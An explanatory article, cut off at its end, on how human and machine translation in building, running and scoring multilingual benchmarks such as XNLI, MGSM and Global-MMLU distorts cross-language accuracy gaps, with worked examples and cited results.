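# Translation Pipelines and the Fairness of Multilingual Model Evaluations

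## Where does translation enter a multilingual evaluation?

A multilingual evaluation gives a language model the same kind of test in several languages and compares the scores. The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with recorded answers, and the score is usually accuracy, the percentage of questions on which the model's answer matches the recorded one. The accuracy gap is the difference between a model's score in its best language, usually English, and its score in another language. Developers and researchers often read the gap as a sign of how much worse the model serves speakers of the other language.

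Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for developers, currently lists Claude models' scores on a test called Global-MMLU, for example, as percentages of each model's English score. In Swahili, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 94.0%. Converting these ratios to points requires the English score. If a model scored 90% in English, a ratio of 94.0% would mean a score of 84.6% in Swahili, a gap of 5.4 points. An earlier version of the page listed Haiku 4.5 at 78.3% in Swahili. Much of the increase since then is probably real progress, but Anthropic changed the test and the reasoning settings along with the models, so the two Haiku figures don't measure quite the same thing.

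Readers want a Swahili score to measure model ability, meaning how well the model would do in Swahili on sound questions, correctly scored. But the score also depends on how the test was made and run. Somebody wrote the questions in English, somebody else translated them into Swahili, an engineer decided how to instruct the model, and a program extracted the answer from its reply. Translation can enter at any of these steps, or earlier, when developers train the model.

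### Making the test

A developer who wants Swahili scores can commission questions in Swahili or translate an English test. Some tests consist of original text, meaning text written in its language from the start. INCLUDE, for example, draws on local exams in 44 languages (Barth and Rehm, *Multilingual European Language Models*, 2025). Scores on such tests are hard to compare across languages. If the Swahili and English exams contain different questions, a lower Swahili score may only mean that the Swahili exam was harder.

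A parallel benchmark avoids this by asking the same questions in every language, which usually means translating an English test. *XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018) gives another reason to translate. People who speak different languages may have slightly different intuitions about how to complete a question-writing task, and translation keeps that variation out of the data. This is a good argument, but it makes the benchmark depend heavily on its translators, and benchmark makers have handled translation in very different ways.

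XNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Conneau and colleagues collected 7,500 such pairs in English and had them professionally translated into 14 other languages, including Swahili and Urdu. The translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately, so that context from one would not affect the translation of the other. The team reused the English labels for the translated pairs.

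*Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) introduced MGSM, a test of school mathematics. Professional translators, all native speakers, translated 250 word problems from the English set GSM8K into ten languages. Each translator signed a declaration not to use machine translation. The vendor had a second translator check a random sample and compared the wording with the output of popular translation services. Five translators worked on Thai, and one each on Swahili, Bengali and Telugu.

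MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, compiled from English sources. MMMLU is a professional human translation of it into 14 languages, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), though the company's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from the same month, puts the number at 13. Global-MMLU, the test behind Anthropic's table, covers 42 languages, including English. For the others, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, combined three kinds of translation: professional translations and corrections for 14 languages, volunteers' and crowdworkers' translations for 11, and plain machine translation for 16. Other versions were translated entirely by machine. Barth and Rehm list one by DeepL, which no human translator validated, and another by ChatGPT. *Building a European Multilingual Evaluation Dataset* (2026), by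 the European Union's translation service and a network of master's programmes, reports on a version in 11 European languages that students helped to make. A score of 80% "on MMLU in German" therefore means rather little unless the reader knows which translation was used.

Belebele tests reading with 900 multiple-choice questions on short passages, in 122 language variants. In *The Belebele Benchmark*, Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023) took the passages from FLORES-200, a collection of English texts with human translations, and wrote the questions in English. People fluent in both languages then translated the questions and answers without machine help, and another annotator proofread and edited each translation.

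Even careful translation can introduce errors and artifacts. A translation error is a change in meaning or a language mistake. Conneau and colleagues found one in the Chinese part of XNLI. The English pair relied on "upright" following from "standing", but the translator rendered "upright" as "sitting upright". This turned an entailment into a contradiction, but the recorded answer stayed the same. A translation artifact preserves the meaning but adds or removes a superficial pattern that affects a model's output. For example, if a premise and a hypothesis share a word in English and the translator, working on them separately, picks two different words, the pair loses an overlap that models rely on.

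Translationese is whatever distinguishes translated text from original text, even when the translation is correct. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, list its usual features: simpler wording, explicit statement of what the source left implicit, more conventional phrasing, and interference from the source language. Benchmark makers sometimes accept more of it on purpose. Bandarkar and colleagues wanted the questions to be equally hard in every language, so they told translators to keep questions and answers aligned with the original passages, knowing that this might increase translationese.

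### Running the test and training the model

Translation can also enter when someone runs the test. In translate-test, the evaluator translates the questions into English, usually by machine, and the model answers the English version. The MGSM team did this with Google Translate as one of several ways of posing its problems. On a parallel benchmark, this means the evaluator translates a Swahili problem back into English, the language it was first written in. Researchers call this round trip back-translation, and they also use it deliberately to paraphrase English text. A translate-test score measures the translation system and the model together, and hardly depends on how well the model reads Swahili.

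In translate-train, developers machine-translate English training data into the target languages and train the model on the result, so a model for Swahili, for example, learns its task from machine-translated Swahili. Conneau and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each language this way. The method was attractive because only English had large numbers of hand-labelled examples.

Two other methods involve no translation system at all. In zero-shot transfer, developers train a multilingual model on a task in English only and then test it in other languages, relying on whatever the model's representations of the languages have in common. In direct prompting, now the ordinary way to use a large language model, the evaluator simply gives the model the question in its own language. (When Anthropic calls its scores "zero-shot", the word has another sense: the prompt contains no worked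 examples.)

However, neither method removes translation from the evaluation if the test itself is a translation. Artetxe and colleagues pointed out that models are usually trained on one type of text and tested on another, and showed that this mismatch alone changes scores. The first three rows below follow their account for a human-translated benchmark.

| Method | Text from which the model learns the task | Text it faces on the test |
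|---|---|---|
| Translate-test | Original English | Machine translation into English |
| Translate-train | Machine translation into the target language | Human translation |
| Zero-shot transfer | Original English | Human translation |
| Direct prompting | No separate training for the task | Human or machine translation, depending on the benchmark |

This matters most for low-resource languages, which have little text for training models or translation systems. When Conneau and colleagues gathered sentences paired with their English translations, they found more than 500,000 pairs for most of their languages, but 64,000 for Urdu and 42,000 for Swahili. Because scarce text hurts both the language model and the translation system, the model is likely to be weakest in the same languages where machine translation is likely to be worst, and either problem could explain a large gap in Swahili.

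### Instructing the model and reading its answer

An evaluator also has to choose the language of the instructions, the worked examples and the model's reasoning. Bandarkar and colleagues gave chat models their instructions in English, whatever the language of the passage. The MGSM team tried worked examples in the language of the question, in English, and in a mixture of languages, and separately varied whether the model reasoned in English or in the language of the question. Because of choices like these, two laboratories can put the same Swahili questions to the same model and report different scores.

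Then a program has to find the answer in the reply. For the gpt-oss models, OpenAI stripped out formatting marks and searched the reply for translations of the word "Answer" in the language of the prompt. This method is sensible, but if a model introduces its choice with a Swahili word that is missing from the list, the program may record a correct answer as a failure, and a table of results won't distinguish it from a wrong answer. The MGSM team lowered this risk by writing every answer in the digits 0 to 9, even for languages whose scripts have their own numerals.

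### Measuring translation quality

BLEU is the oldest of three measures of translation quality that are common in this field. It compares a machine translation with a human translation of the same text, counting how many of the machine's sequences of one to four words also occur in the human version, and it penalises output that is too short. Scores run from 0 to 100. The systems that Conneau and colleagues used scored 49.3 from English into French and 24.6 from English into Swahili. The gap probably reflects a real difference in quality, but it doesn't reliably measure the size of that difference. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) includes BLEU among the measures that can mislead in languages with rich word-formation or unsettled spelling, where a good translation may share few exact words with the human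 version.

COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. It takes the source text, the translation and usually a human reference, and predicts the rating a person would give. Because it runs automatically, it can screen a whole benchmark for suspect items. The DeepL version of MMLU was screened this way, and low-scoring samples were then checked by hand. COMET also has biases. Barth and Rehm note that its scores shift with the amount of translationese in the text.

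In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained human annotators mark each error in a translation, label its type (such as mistranslation or grammar) and grade its severity. The score is a weighted count of these errors, in which a major error commonly counts five times as much as a minor one. The process is slow and expensive, but it shows what went wrong and where.

None of the three tests whether a benchmark question's recorded answer is still right after translation. One wrong word in one option can ruin a multiple-choice question while barely changing the BLEU score of the whole text, and clumsy phrasing can lower every measure even when the question is still answerable.

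### A gap without a difference in ability

A few mistranslated questions can create a score gap between languages even when a model is equally able in both. Suppose a model answers 90% of sound questions correctly in both English and Swahili. A translator mistranslates ten of 100 questions into Swahili, and on those ten the model's answer matches the recorded one only 30% of the time. The model then scores 81 points on the 90 sound questions and 3 on the other ten. Its total is 84 in Swahili against 90 in English, a 6-point gap that comes entirely from the translation.

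In general, if *e* is the share of damaged questions, *a* the model's accuracy on sound questions and *b* its accuracy on damaged ones, then

score = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *b*, and the false gap = *e* × (*a* − *b*).

Here that is 0.10 × (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.06, or 6 points. A weaker model that gets 60% of sound questions right, and the same 30% of damaged ones, loses only 3 points to the same ten questions. Bad translations lower a stronger model's score more, so the gap between languages can widen as models improve, even if they improve equally on sound questions in both languages.

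It also suggests caution about very small gaps. Anthropic gives only the ratio for Fable 5.2, but if the model scored 90% in English, its Swahili score would be about 0.7 points lower. With the same 90% and 30% as before, errors in 1.2% of the Swahili questions would account for the whole gap.

A score of 84 doesn't show that the translation is flawed either, because a model that can answer only 84% of sound Swahili questions would get the same score on a flawless translation. Someone has to check the questions to find out whether the translation lowered the score.

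### How common translated tests are

The best recent count comes from an October 2026 survey by Uppadhyay and colleagues, which covers 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 separate datasets in 219 languages. The team found the benchmarks through literature searches, leaderboards and community repositories. They then used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to extract the languages, how each dataset was built, and a supporting passage for each finding from each benchmark's paper. Human reviewers checked the results against the sources. The team counted a dataset only once if several benchmarks reused it.

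The headline figure counts each dataset once for every language it covers. Of these dataset-language pairs, 56% are translated, 36% are original text and 8% are partly adapted. When each dataset is counted only once, 35% are translations from English and 53% are original. The counts differ because translated datasets tend to cover many more languages. For example, a reading test in 122 variants adds 122 pairs to the first count and one dataset to the second. The first count is more useful for understanding what kind of test produced a score in a given language, though a few very broad datasets can skew it. The benchmarks also aren't a random sample of what laboratories run.

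Translation is also unevenly spread. In the lowest of the survey's six resource classes, only about 20% of the pairs are original text, against about 40% in the highest. Sub-Saharan Africa is a partial exception, with the largest share of original text of any region, because researchers built datasets specifically for African languages. Model developers rarely use these datasets. Across 23 recent model releases, Uppadhyay and colleagues found benchmarks such as AfroBench and IrokoBench almost entirely absent, while MGSM, which appeared four times, was among the three multilingual tests cited most.

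## What happens to scores when test questions are translated into English?

In translate-test, the evaluator translates the question into English, along with any passage and answer options, and keeps the recorded answer unchanged. In older work, a classifier trained on English examples of the task usually answered the translated questions. Now a general language model usually answers them, and often the same model also translates them.

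*Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification* (Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways scores can drop. (In this section, "Artetxe" refers to the 2023 team, not the 2020 paper on translation artifacts that Artetxe also led.) The first is information lost through translation errors or artifacts.

Translation can lower scores by changing a sentence's meaning or by translating the same word in two different ways. *T3L* (Jauregi Unanue, Haffari and Piccardi, 2023) gives an example of each from XNLI, which tests whether one sentence entails another. A Swahili premise means roughly that the speaker got instructions to go to Washington in late 1962, and the hypothesis is that the speaker was told to go there. The recorded answer is entailment. The paper's system translated the premise as "I got some information from somewhere in Washington, D.C.", and the classifier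 answered "neutral", which is sensible for the English pair but counts as wrong. In a Spanish pair, the system translated "agentes" as "operatives" in one sentence and "agents" in the other. Both translations were acceptable, but the classifier missed the entailment.

The second loss comes from the mismatch between training and test text. A classifier trained on original English may do worse on machine-translated English, even if the translation loses no information.

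Despite these losses, translate-test has the advantage that the evaluator can use an English-only model, which is usually better at English than a multilingual model of the same size because it doesn't have to share its capacity among languages. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), extending a fixed-size model from 7 languages to 100 lowered its overall XNLI accuracy from 71.8% to 67.7%.

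### Two opposite verdicts

For years it was unclear whether the advantage outweighs the losses, because two well-known papers reached opposite results. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* introduced the multilingual model XLM-R and compared it on XNLI with RoBERTa, a similar English-only model that received the questions translated into English. RoBERTa averaged 77.8%. XLM-R averaged 80.9% on the untranslated questions when trained on the task in English only, and 83.6% when its training data included machine translations. RoBERTa trailed the English-trained XLM-R by 1.2 points in French and by 7.2 in Swahili.

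*XCOPA* (2020) introduced a test of commonsense reasoning in which a model picks the more plausible of two causes or effects of an event. RoBERTa, an English-only model, was tested on questions translated by Google Translate. It beat the multilingual models in every language Google Translate covered except Thai. The paper attributed this advantage more to RoBERTa than to the translation. When the multilingual model XLM-R answered both the original and translated questions, translation raised its scores in five languages and lowered them in four.

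Artetxe and colleagues noticed that the two papers had used different translations. They ran RoBERTa on six tasks and varied only the translation system. They translated all six datasets with NLLB, an open translation model from Meta, and also used the official English translations that came with two of them, XNLI and XCOPA. They tested NLLB unmodified and in two adapted versions. To adapt it, they translated each task's English training data into the other languages and trained NLLB to recover the original English. One version was trained on individual sentences and the other on all the sentences of an example together.

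| Model and translation | XNLI accuracy (%) | XCOPA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, official translations | 76.8 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa, plain NLLB | 79.9 | 72.9 |
| RoBERTa, NLLB adapted to sentences | 80.8 | 72.9 |
| RoBERTa, NLLB adapted to whole documents | 83.8 | 76.3 |
| XLM-R, no translation (zero-shot transfer) | 80.1 | 69.1 |

Translate-test scored 3.1 points lower with the official translations than with plain NLLB on XNLI, but 3.0 points higher on XCOPA. With the official translations, it trailed zero-shot transfer by 3.3 points on XNLI and led by 6.8 on XCOPA, a difference of 10.1 points between the two tests. With plain NLLB on both, it trailed by 0.2 and led by 3.8, a difference of 4.0. On these figures, the choice of translation system accounts for about six of the ten points.

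The rest probably reflects differences between the tasks. Artetxe and colleagues found that a stronger English model helps most on tasks that require commonsense or factual knowledge and hardly helps with judging the sentiment of a review.

Translating whole examples together helped much more on XNLI than adapting NLLB to single sentences. This may be because a system that translates both sentences together is more likely to translate a repeated word the same way both times, which would have helped with the Spanish "agentes". The gains on the other four tasks were smaller: 2.0 points over plain NLLB on XStoryCloze (choosing the ending of a short story), 0.7 on MARC (predicting the star rating of an Amazon review), 0.5 on PAWS-X (recognising paraphrases) and none on EXAMS (school exam questions).

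The format of a question also affects how much translation damages it. The estimated damage was worst on a set of multiple-choice science questions, which contain technical terms and answer options too short to translate well out of context. It was small on XStoryCloze, where each example is five short, simple sentences.

### Training the English model on translated English

Artetxe and colleagues also addressed the mismatch by making the training data more like the test data. They translated each English training example into every target language and back, then added the results to the original examples. RoBERTa therefore learned the task partly from translated English like that in the test. They still used plain NLLB to translate the test data.

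This raised XNLI accuracy from 79.9% to 85.2%, a larger gain than from any change of translator. PAWS-X rose by 2.6 points, XStoryCloze by 1.9, XCOPA by 1.4 and MARC by 1.2, while EXAMS fell by 0.1. Some of the gain may come from more varied examples, since the method multiplies the training set. Adding the document-level translator brought XNLI to 85.9% but lowered PAWS-X slightly. The gains from the two remedies overlap, as expected if both reduce the same mismatch.

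With both remedies, RoBERTa beat the best XLM-R results by 2.0 points on average. Translate-test had looked weak partly because earlier researchers had used weak translations and had done nothing about the mismatch. Translate-train, which uses translation only to prepare training data, suffers less from a poor translator. Replacing the official XNLI translations with NLLB's changed its score by only 0.2 points, against 3.1 for translate-test. (These figures follow the paper's tables. Its text attaches them to the wrong methods.)

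### How good does the translation have to be?

Jauregi Unanue and colleagues measured how accuracy changes as a translator improves. They linked a translator to a classifier so that the classifier's errors could also help train the translator. For each uncertain word, the translator gave the classifier a weighted mixture of possible English words instead of a single word.

A translator that had not been trained on Greek had a BLEU score of 0.32 out of 100 from Greek into English. With its translations, accuracy on the Greek part of XNLI was 33.57%, about what guessing among three answers would give. Training the translator on about 30,000 sentence pairs from TED talks raised BLEU to 38.61 and accuracy to 70.03%. For Swahili, training on fewer than 8,000 pairs raised BLEU from 3.53 to 26.36 and accuracy from 41.23% to 59.68%.

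They also saved versions of the translator during training and plotted XNLI accuracy against BLEU. For Greek, accuracy rose steadily and was still rising at the end. For Spanish, it levelled off at a BLEU score of about 22 and later dipped slightly. So there is no single BLEU score above which a translation is good enough for testing. They measured BLEU on translated talks and accuracy on XNLI, so the plots can't show which translation mistakes lowered accuracy. But the Spanish curve does show that a translator's BLEU score can keep rising without raising accuracy on the test.

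### Direct prompting against translation in current models

Large language models changed the comparison between translated and untranslated questions, because a single model can be strong in English and usable in many other languages. The best result on XCOPA had been about 76%, from RoBERTa with translated questions. In 2022, *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* reported that Google's PaLM-540B did 14% better on the untranslated questions, after seeing four worked examples with reasoning in English.

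For newer models, the effect on scores depends mainly on the language. In *No One Fits All*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-v3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B in ten languages. In one condition, the question and the instructions were both in the test language. In the other, English instructions told the model to translate the question into English itself and then answer it. These are some of the results on Global-MMLU, the multiple-choice exam behind Anthropic's table.

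| Language | DeepSeek, direct (%) | DeepSeek, translating first (%) | Llama, direct (%) | Llama, translating first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.4 | 86.0 | 79.5 | 78.5 |
| German | 84.6 | 85.5 | 79.7 | 76.9 |
| Bengali | 79.9 | 83.0 | 69.8 | 72.9 |
| Swahili | 71.7 | 79.2 | 67.1 | 69.8 |
| Sinhala | 72.0 | 80.0 | 54.4 | 67.0 |
| Yoruba | 39.0 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 43.0 |
| Korean | 36.1 | 84.8 | 60.5 | 76.5 |

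Translating test questions into English barely changes scores in Chinese and German, though it slightly lowers Llama's, and it raises scores a lot in Sinhala and Yoruba. Wu and colleagues compared the models' translations with the original English and found the largest gains where the translations were worst. In the worst tenth, DeepSeek gained 14.2 points, against 9.3 overall. This is because the worst translations come mostly from low-resource languages, where the model scores even lower on the untranslated questions.

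A model's average score can rise after translation even though it gets some questions wrong that it had answered correctly before. DeepSeek scored 72.5% directly and 81.7% after translating, and it got 88.3% of the questions right by at least one of the two methods. This means 15.8% of the questions went from wrong to right with translation and 6.6% went from right to wrong, a net gain of about nine points. Some answers would change anyway if the same prompt ran twice.

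Korean doesn't fit the pattern. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model saw too little Korean in training, but their other results make this unlikely. When they kept the questions in Korean and put only the instructions in English, the score rose from 36.7% to 86.6%, the same as with translation. (The caption of this comparison names Llama, but the numbers fit DeepSeek.) With a different set of Korean instructions, the model scored 77.6%. A model that could hardly read Korean couldn't have reached either score. The more likely cause is the first set of Korean instructions, which Google Translate had produced and which required the answer in an exact format.

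Averaged over the ten languages, scores were 75.4% with everything in the test language, 83.7% with only the instructions in English, and 84.0% with the questions translated too. Without Korean, the averages were 79.7%, 83.4% and 83.7%. English instructions alone therefore produced most of the apparent benefit of translating the questions. They probably led the model to reason in English, which may be why scores rose. Translating the questions added more in Sinhala (80.8% to 82.7%) and Swahili (79.6% to 81.0%), but nothing in Yoruba.

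English instructions aren't always better, though. In *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025), English system prompts (the standing instructions given before the question) did slightly worse than prompts in the question's language, averaged over three models and three benchmarks. In *How and Where to Translate?* (2025), putting any part of the prompt into Hindi or French lowered the accuracy of a Llama and a Mistral model, but most of these changes helped the multilingual BLOOMZ models. To measure the effect of translating the questions, an evaluator has to keep the language of the instructions fixed.

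The effect of translation also depends on the task, especially for Llama, the weaker of Wu and colleagues' two models. On MMLU-ProX, a harder exam with more answer options, Llama lost 6.7 points in German, 6.0 in Chinese and even 1.7 in Swahili when it translated the questions first, but it gained 17.4 in Yoruba. On XQuAD, where the model has to find the answer in a passage, it lost 4.4 points in Hindi, and on XCOPA it gained 6.0 in Swahili. DeepSeek never lost more than about one point on any of these tests. A model that translates for itself needs to be good at translation as well as at the task, and Llama may not have been good enough to translate long, difficult questions accurately.

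*Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (Mitra and Agrawal, 2026) reports an even larger difference between two small models. The instructions were always in English. On the reading test Belebele, replacing Urdu and Yoruba text with English raised Qwen 3 4B's accuracy from 45.95% to 85.44%, but left Llama 3.1 8B at about 44%. If both models received the same English text, poor translation can't explain Llama's result, because Qwen's score shows that the text still had the information needed to answer the questions. Llama also scored about 82% on the English versions for high-resource languages. Its result is puzzling, and I would not read it as evidence that translation fails in Urdu and Yoruba.

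### Questions that began in English

The largest gains from translation should come in languages that models hardly know, such as Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada. In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) built an Inuktitut translator, trained partly on the proceedings of Nunavut's legislature. It averaged a BLEU score of 32.80 from Inuktitut into English, compared with 29.16 for Microsoft's commercial translator and 14.80 for GPT-5 with five examples in the prompt.

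They then gave three OpenAI models a multiple-choice exam in English, in Inuktitut, and in their system's English translation of the Inuktitut. Accuracy fell by more than 50% when the questions were in Inuktitut. Translating the questions into English first raised accuracy by 14.6 points for GPT-4o, 14.42 for GPT-4.1 and 11.5 for GPT-5. These gains were large but made up only part of the loss.

However, the exam was Global MMLU-Lite, which human experts had translated from English into Inuktitut. A translated question tends to follow the structure of the English and use concepts that English has words for, so it is probably easier to translate back than a question an Inuktitut speaker wrote. Artetxe and colleagues mention this possibility as a limitation of their work. The gain could be smaller for questions originally written in Inuktitut. A multiple-choice test also doesn't require translating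 the reply back into Inuktitut, which an Inuktitut speaker would need.

The results on the six tasks from 2023 are consistent with this worry. On the four tasks translated from English, RoBERTa with both remedies beat zero-shot transfer by 2.2 to 6.6 points. The other two, MARC and EXAMS, use original reviews and exam questions. There, RoBERTa lost by 1.5 points on MARC and won by only 0.4 on EXAMS. Two tasks are too few to settle the matter, particularly since reviews and exams differ from the other tasks in other ways. But most of the evidence for translate-test comes from text translated from English, which is the kind most likely to favour it.

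Recent results are mixed. *CulturALL* (2026) tests models on tasks grounded in particular cultures. The score on English translations of its questions was 36.40%, 8.08% lower than on the original versions, and the paper suggests that translation loses cultural context. Wu and colleagues found that translating into English first helped on the Global-MMLU questions labelled culturally sensitive, raising the average score from 72.3% to 81.7%. This may be because those questions were first written in English, so translating them back restores their original wording.

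Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, found that machine translation into English improved accuracy on claims collected by European fact-checkers. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 24.74% to 64.21% on Greek claims and from 17.89% to 50.53% on Romanian ones, while Qwen 2.5 7B gained only 4.21 and 8.42 points, respectively. But Shah scored only claims whose correct verdict was "refuted", so a model would also improve if it were just more likely to reject claims in English. Shah attributes part of the remaining gap between these scores and Llama's 80% on English claims to context lost in translation, but the English claims were different ones and may just have been easier.

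### What a translate-test gap measures

Suppose a model scores 90% on a test in English and 82% on the Swahili version after it is machine-translated into English. The 8-point gap depends on how much the translation lost and how well the model handles the translated text. Artetxe and colleagues' XNLI results show that either factor can change the score by several points. RoBERTa gained up to 7.0 points from better translations alone, and 5.3 from retraining alone. Because RoBERTa is an English-only model, neither gain reflects an ability to read the other languages.

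Translating test questions into English, known as translate-test, is a reasonable way to evaluate a product that translates its users' questions before answering them, as long as the test uses the same translator and its questions resemble what users write.

If the model does its own translating, the score also depends on its knowledge of Swahili, because it has to understand the question to translate it. The score still doesn't measure whether the model can explain the answer in Swahili. If the benchmark's translators made a mistake in the Swahili question, an accurate translation into English will preserve it, and a model that answers the English question correctly may still lose the point.

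## Why does training on translated text raise scores on translated tests?

The usual argument for translate-train, or training a model on English examples machine-translated into other languages, is that a model should learn a task in the language it will be tested in. Results on the entailment test XNLI seemed to support this, because adding machine translations to the training data raised the multilingual model XLM-R's average score by 2.7 points over training on English alone.

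But adding translations changes two things at once. The training data is now in the test languages, and it is also translated text, as most of XNLI is. In 2020, Artetxe and colleagues separated the two by training on translations into a language that isn't on the test. (The 2023 paper that Artetxe also led comes up further down, always with its year.)

### Training on Finnish

The team started from MultiNLI, the English training set usually used with XNLI, and made four more versions of it. Two were English paraphrases, made by back-translating each sentence through Spanish or Finnish. The other two were machine translations into Spanish and Finnish. All versions had the same number of examples, and a repeated sentence got the same translation each time. This ruled out earlier researchers' explanation for such gains, that translation gives a model more varied examples.

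They trained XLM-R five times on each version, with different random seeds, and tested it on XNLI's development set. Finnish is not one of XNLI's 15 languages.

XNLI couldn't show how the models would do on text originally written in a language other than English, and every non-English test of this task that the team knew of was a translation. So they wrote a new test in Spanish. They collected premises from five Spanish websites, including a newspaper and a literature blog, and asked native speakers to write an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory hypothesis for each. This gave 2,490 pairs, as many as in XNLI's development set. The team then had professionals translate the pairs into English, and also made a machine-translated version.

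| Training text | XNLI, average of 15 languages (%) | XNLI English, original (%) | XNLI Spanish, translated (%) | New set in Spanish, original (%) | New set in English, human translation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 81.0 | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.0 | 77.5 |
| English, back-translated through Spanish | 83.1 | 90.3 | 87.1 | 81.4 | 78.6 |
| English, back-translated through Finnish | 83.2 | 89.7 | 86.5 | 80.8 | 78.8 |
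| Machine-translated Spanish | 82.9 | 90.2 | 87.5 | 81.3 | 78.4 |
| Machine-translated Finnish | 83.4 | 90.4 | 87.1 | 81.1 | 78.3 |

Training on any of the four translated versions raised the XNLI average, by 1.9 to 2.4 points. The Finnish version raised it most, even though the model trained on it had seen no labelled examples in any of the 15 test languages. That model's Swahili score rose from 72.8% to 76.5%, and the average gap between English and the other languages shrank from 10.0 points to 7.3.

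The gains disappeared on original text. No translated version of the training data beat the original version on original English. On original Spanish, the five results lie within 0.6 points of each other, and scores varied by about 0.3 points between seeds. Training on Spanish, which the usual argument recommends for a Spanish test, gained 2.0 points on the translated Spanish pairs but only 0.3 on the original ones.

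The new set also reversed the gap between the two languages. After training on original English, XLM-R scored 5.0 points lower in Spanish than in English on XNLI, but 3.5 points higher in Spanish on the new set. Both times, it scored higher in the language the test was originally written in. Translation quality alone doesn't explain this, because XLM-R did slightly better on the machine-translated English version (78.5%) than on the professionally translated one.

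The result was even odder for translate-test, where the test questions are machine-translated into English. XLM-R averaged 77.9% after training on original English and 80.5% after training on machine-translated Finnish. The mismatch between original and machine-translated text lowered accuracy more than the mismatch between Finnish and English.

### Shared words as a cue

Artetxe and colleagues trace the effect to the words a premise and its hypothesis share. In the English data, entailed hypotheses often repeat words from the premise, so models learn to treat many shared words as a sign of entailment.

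XNLI's translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately, so the two share fewer words in many translated pairs than in the English ones. The entailment still holds, but a model trained on original English becomes less likely to predict "entailment".

When the team machine-translated the training data, they also translated premises and hypotheses separately. As in the translated tests, this probably caused some words shared by a premise and its hypothesis to be translated differently, so the model learned to rely less on shared words. That reduced reliance would carry over from Finnish to Swahili, or to any other language with translated pairs.

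The models' answers fit this explanation. Each of the three answers is correct for a third of the pairs. After training on original English, XLM-R answered "entailment" for 32.4% of the English pairs, but for only 27.0% on average in the other languages, where it answered "neutral" too often. It therefore missed an entailment in at least 6.3% of the pairs in those languages. After training on English back-translated through Finnish, it answered "entailment" 33.1% of the time.

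The team then measured how much this bias lowers accuracy. A classifier gives each possible answer a score and picks the highest. They added a constant to each answer's score, separately for each language, until the model chose each answer as often as it was correct. This raised the XNLI average of the English-trained model from 81.0% to 82.4%, but the Finnish-trained one only from 83.4% to 83.8%, so the Finnish-trained model's lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.4. Setting the constants this way uses knowledge of the test's answers, which the team calls a form of cheating, and they used it only for diagnosis. The constants are the same for every pair in a language, whether or not the pair lost a shared word, so some of the remaining 1.4 points may have the same cause.

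In English tests, training the English-only model RoBERTa on data translated into Finnish and back raised its score from 64.9% to 80.6% on pairs designed to mislead a model that relies on shared words. Its score fell from 72.9% to 56.6% on pairs that depend on opposites and from 65.7% to 57.2% on numerical reasoning, possibly because back-translation often changes the exact word or number that decides such a pair. Translated training data made the model rely less on shared words, a cue that works poorly in translated tests, but didn't make it better at inference in general.

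The effect was much weaker in question answering, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. Researchers score this task with F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the recorded one. On XQuAD, a human-translated test, XLM-R's average F1 was 79.0 after training on original English and between 78.7 and 79.5 after training on the translated versions. XQuAD's translators worked on questions and passages together, so they were more likely to translate a word the same way in both. The official machine translations of MLQA, another question-answering test, into English treat questions and passages separately. Back-translated training data did raise RoBERTa's score on that test, but only from 61.8 to 62.4. The size of the artifact seems to depend heavily on how the translation was done.

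### Was the gap too large, or the English score too high?

Artetxe and colleagues concluded that researchers had overestimated the gap on XNLI. Researchers had attributed the whole difference between English and, for example, Greek to the change of language, though part of it comes from the change from original to translated text. Artetxe and colleagues suggest that this second loss can be much larger than the first. The results above clearly show that the gap was overestimated, but not by how much. Training on Finnish removed 2.7 of the 10.0 points, but probably not the whole effect of translation, because machine-translated training data only partly resembles human-translated test data.

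The paper also acknowledges that the artifact may be in the original English data. A premise can share many words with a hypothesis without entailing it, so a model that relies on shared words gets some English pairs right for a bad reason. Translation removes some of this overlap. On this view, the English score is too high, and the scores in other languages are closer to the model's actual ability. On either view, the gap in scores exaggerates the difference in ability between languages. But the two views imply different estimates of how good the model is, and a developer who tried to fix the translated scores by restoring the shared words would only spread the English shortcut to more languages.

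### When the test language does matter

A later experiment repeated the Finnish result with more languages and also found a case where the usual argument holds. Upadhyay and Upadhya (*XNLI 2.0*, 2023) translated MultiNLI into XNLI's 14 other languages with Google Translate. They trained a smaller version of XLM-R separately on each of the 15 languages, then tested every model in every language. The model trained on English had the lowest average on the usual XNLI test, 73.1%. The models trained on translations averaged between 74.2% and 75.3%, with the highest score from the one trained on Thai.

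In French, the model trained on French scored 78.6%, only 1.0 point above the average for models trained on other translations. In Swahili, the Swahili-trained model scored 70.8%, against an average of 66.5% for the other translations and 65.0% for English. Training on a translation into another language therefore added about 1.5 points in Swahili, and training on Swahili itself added another 4.3. Artetxe and colleagues had argued that translate-train works because the training text is translated, not because it is in the target language. That seems right for Spanish and French, but the target language matters more in Swahili, perhaps because the model was weaker in Swahili before this training.

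Translate-train also helps less consistently across tasks than the XNLI results suggest. In 2023, Artetxe and colleagues tested it on six tasks by training XLM-R on the original English examples and machine translations of them into each task's languages.

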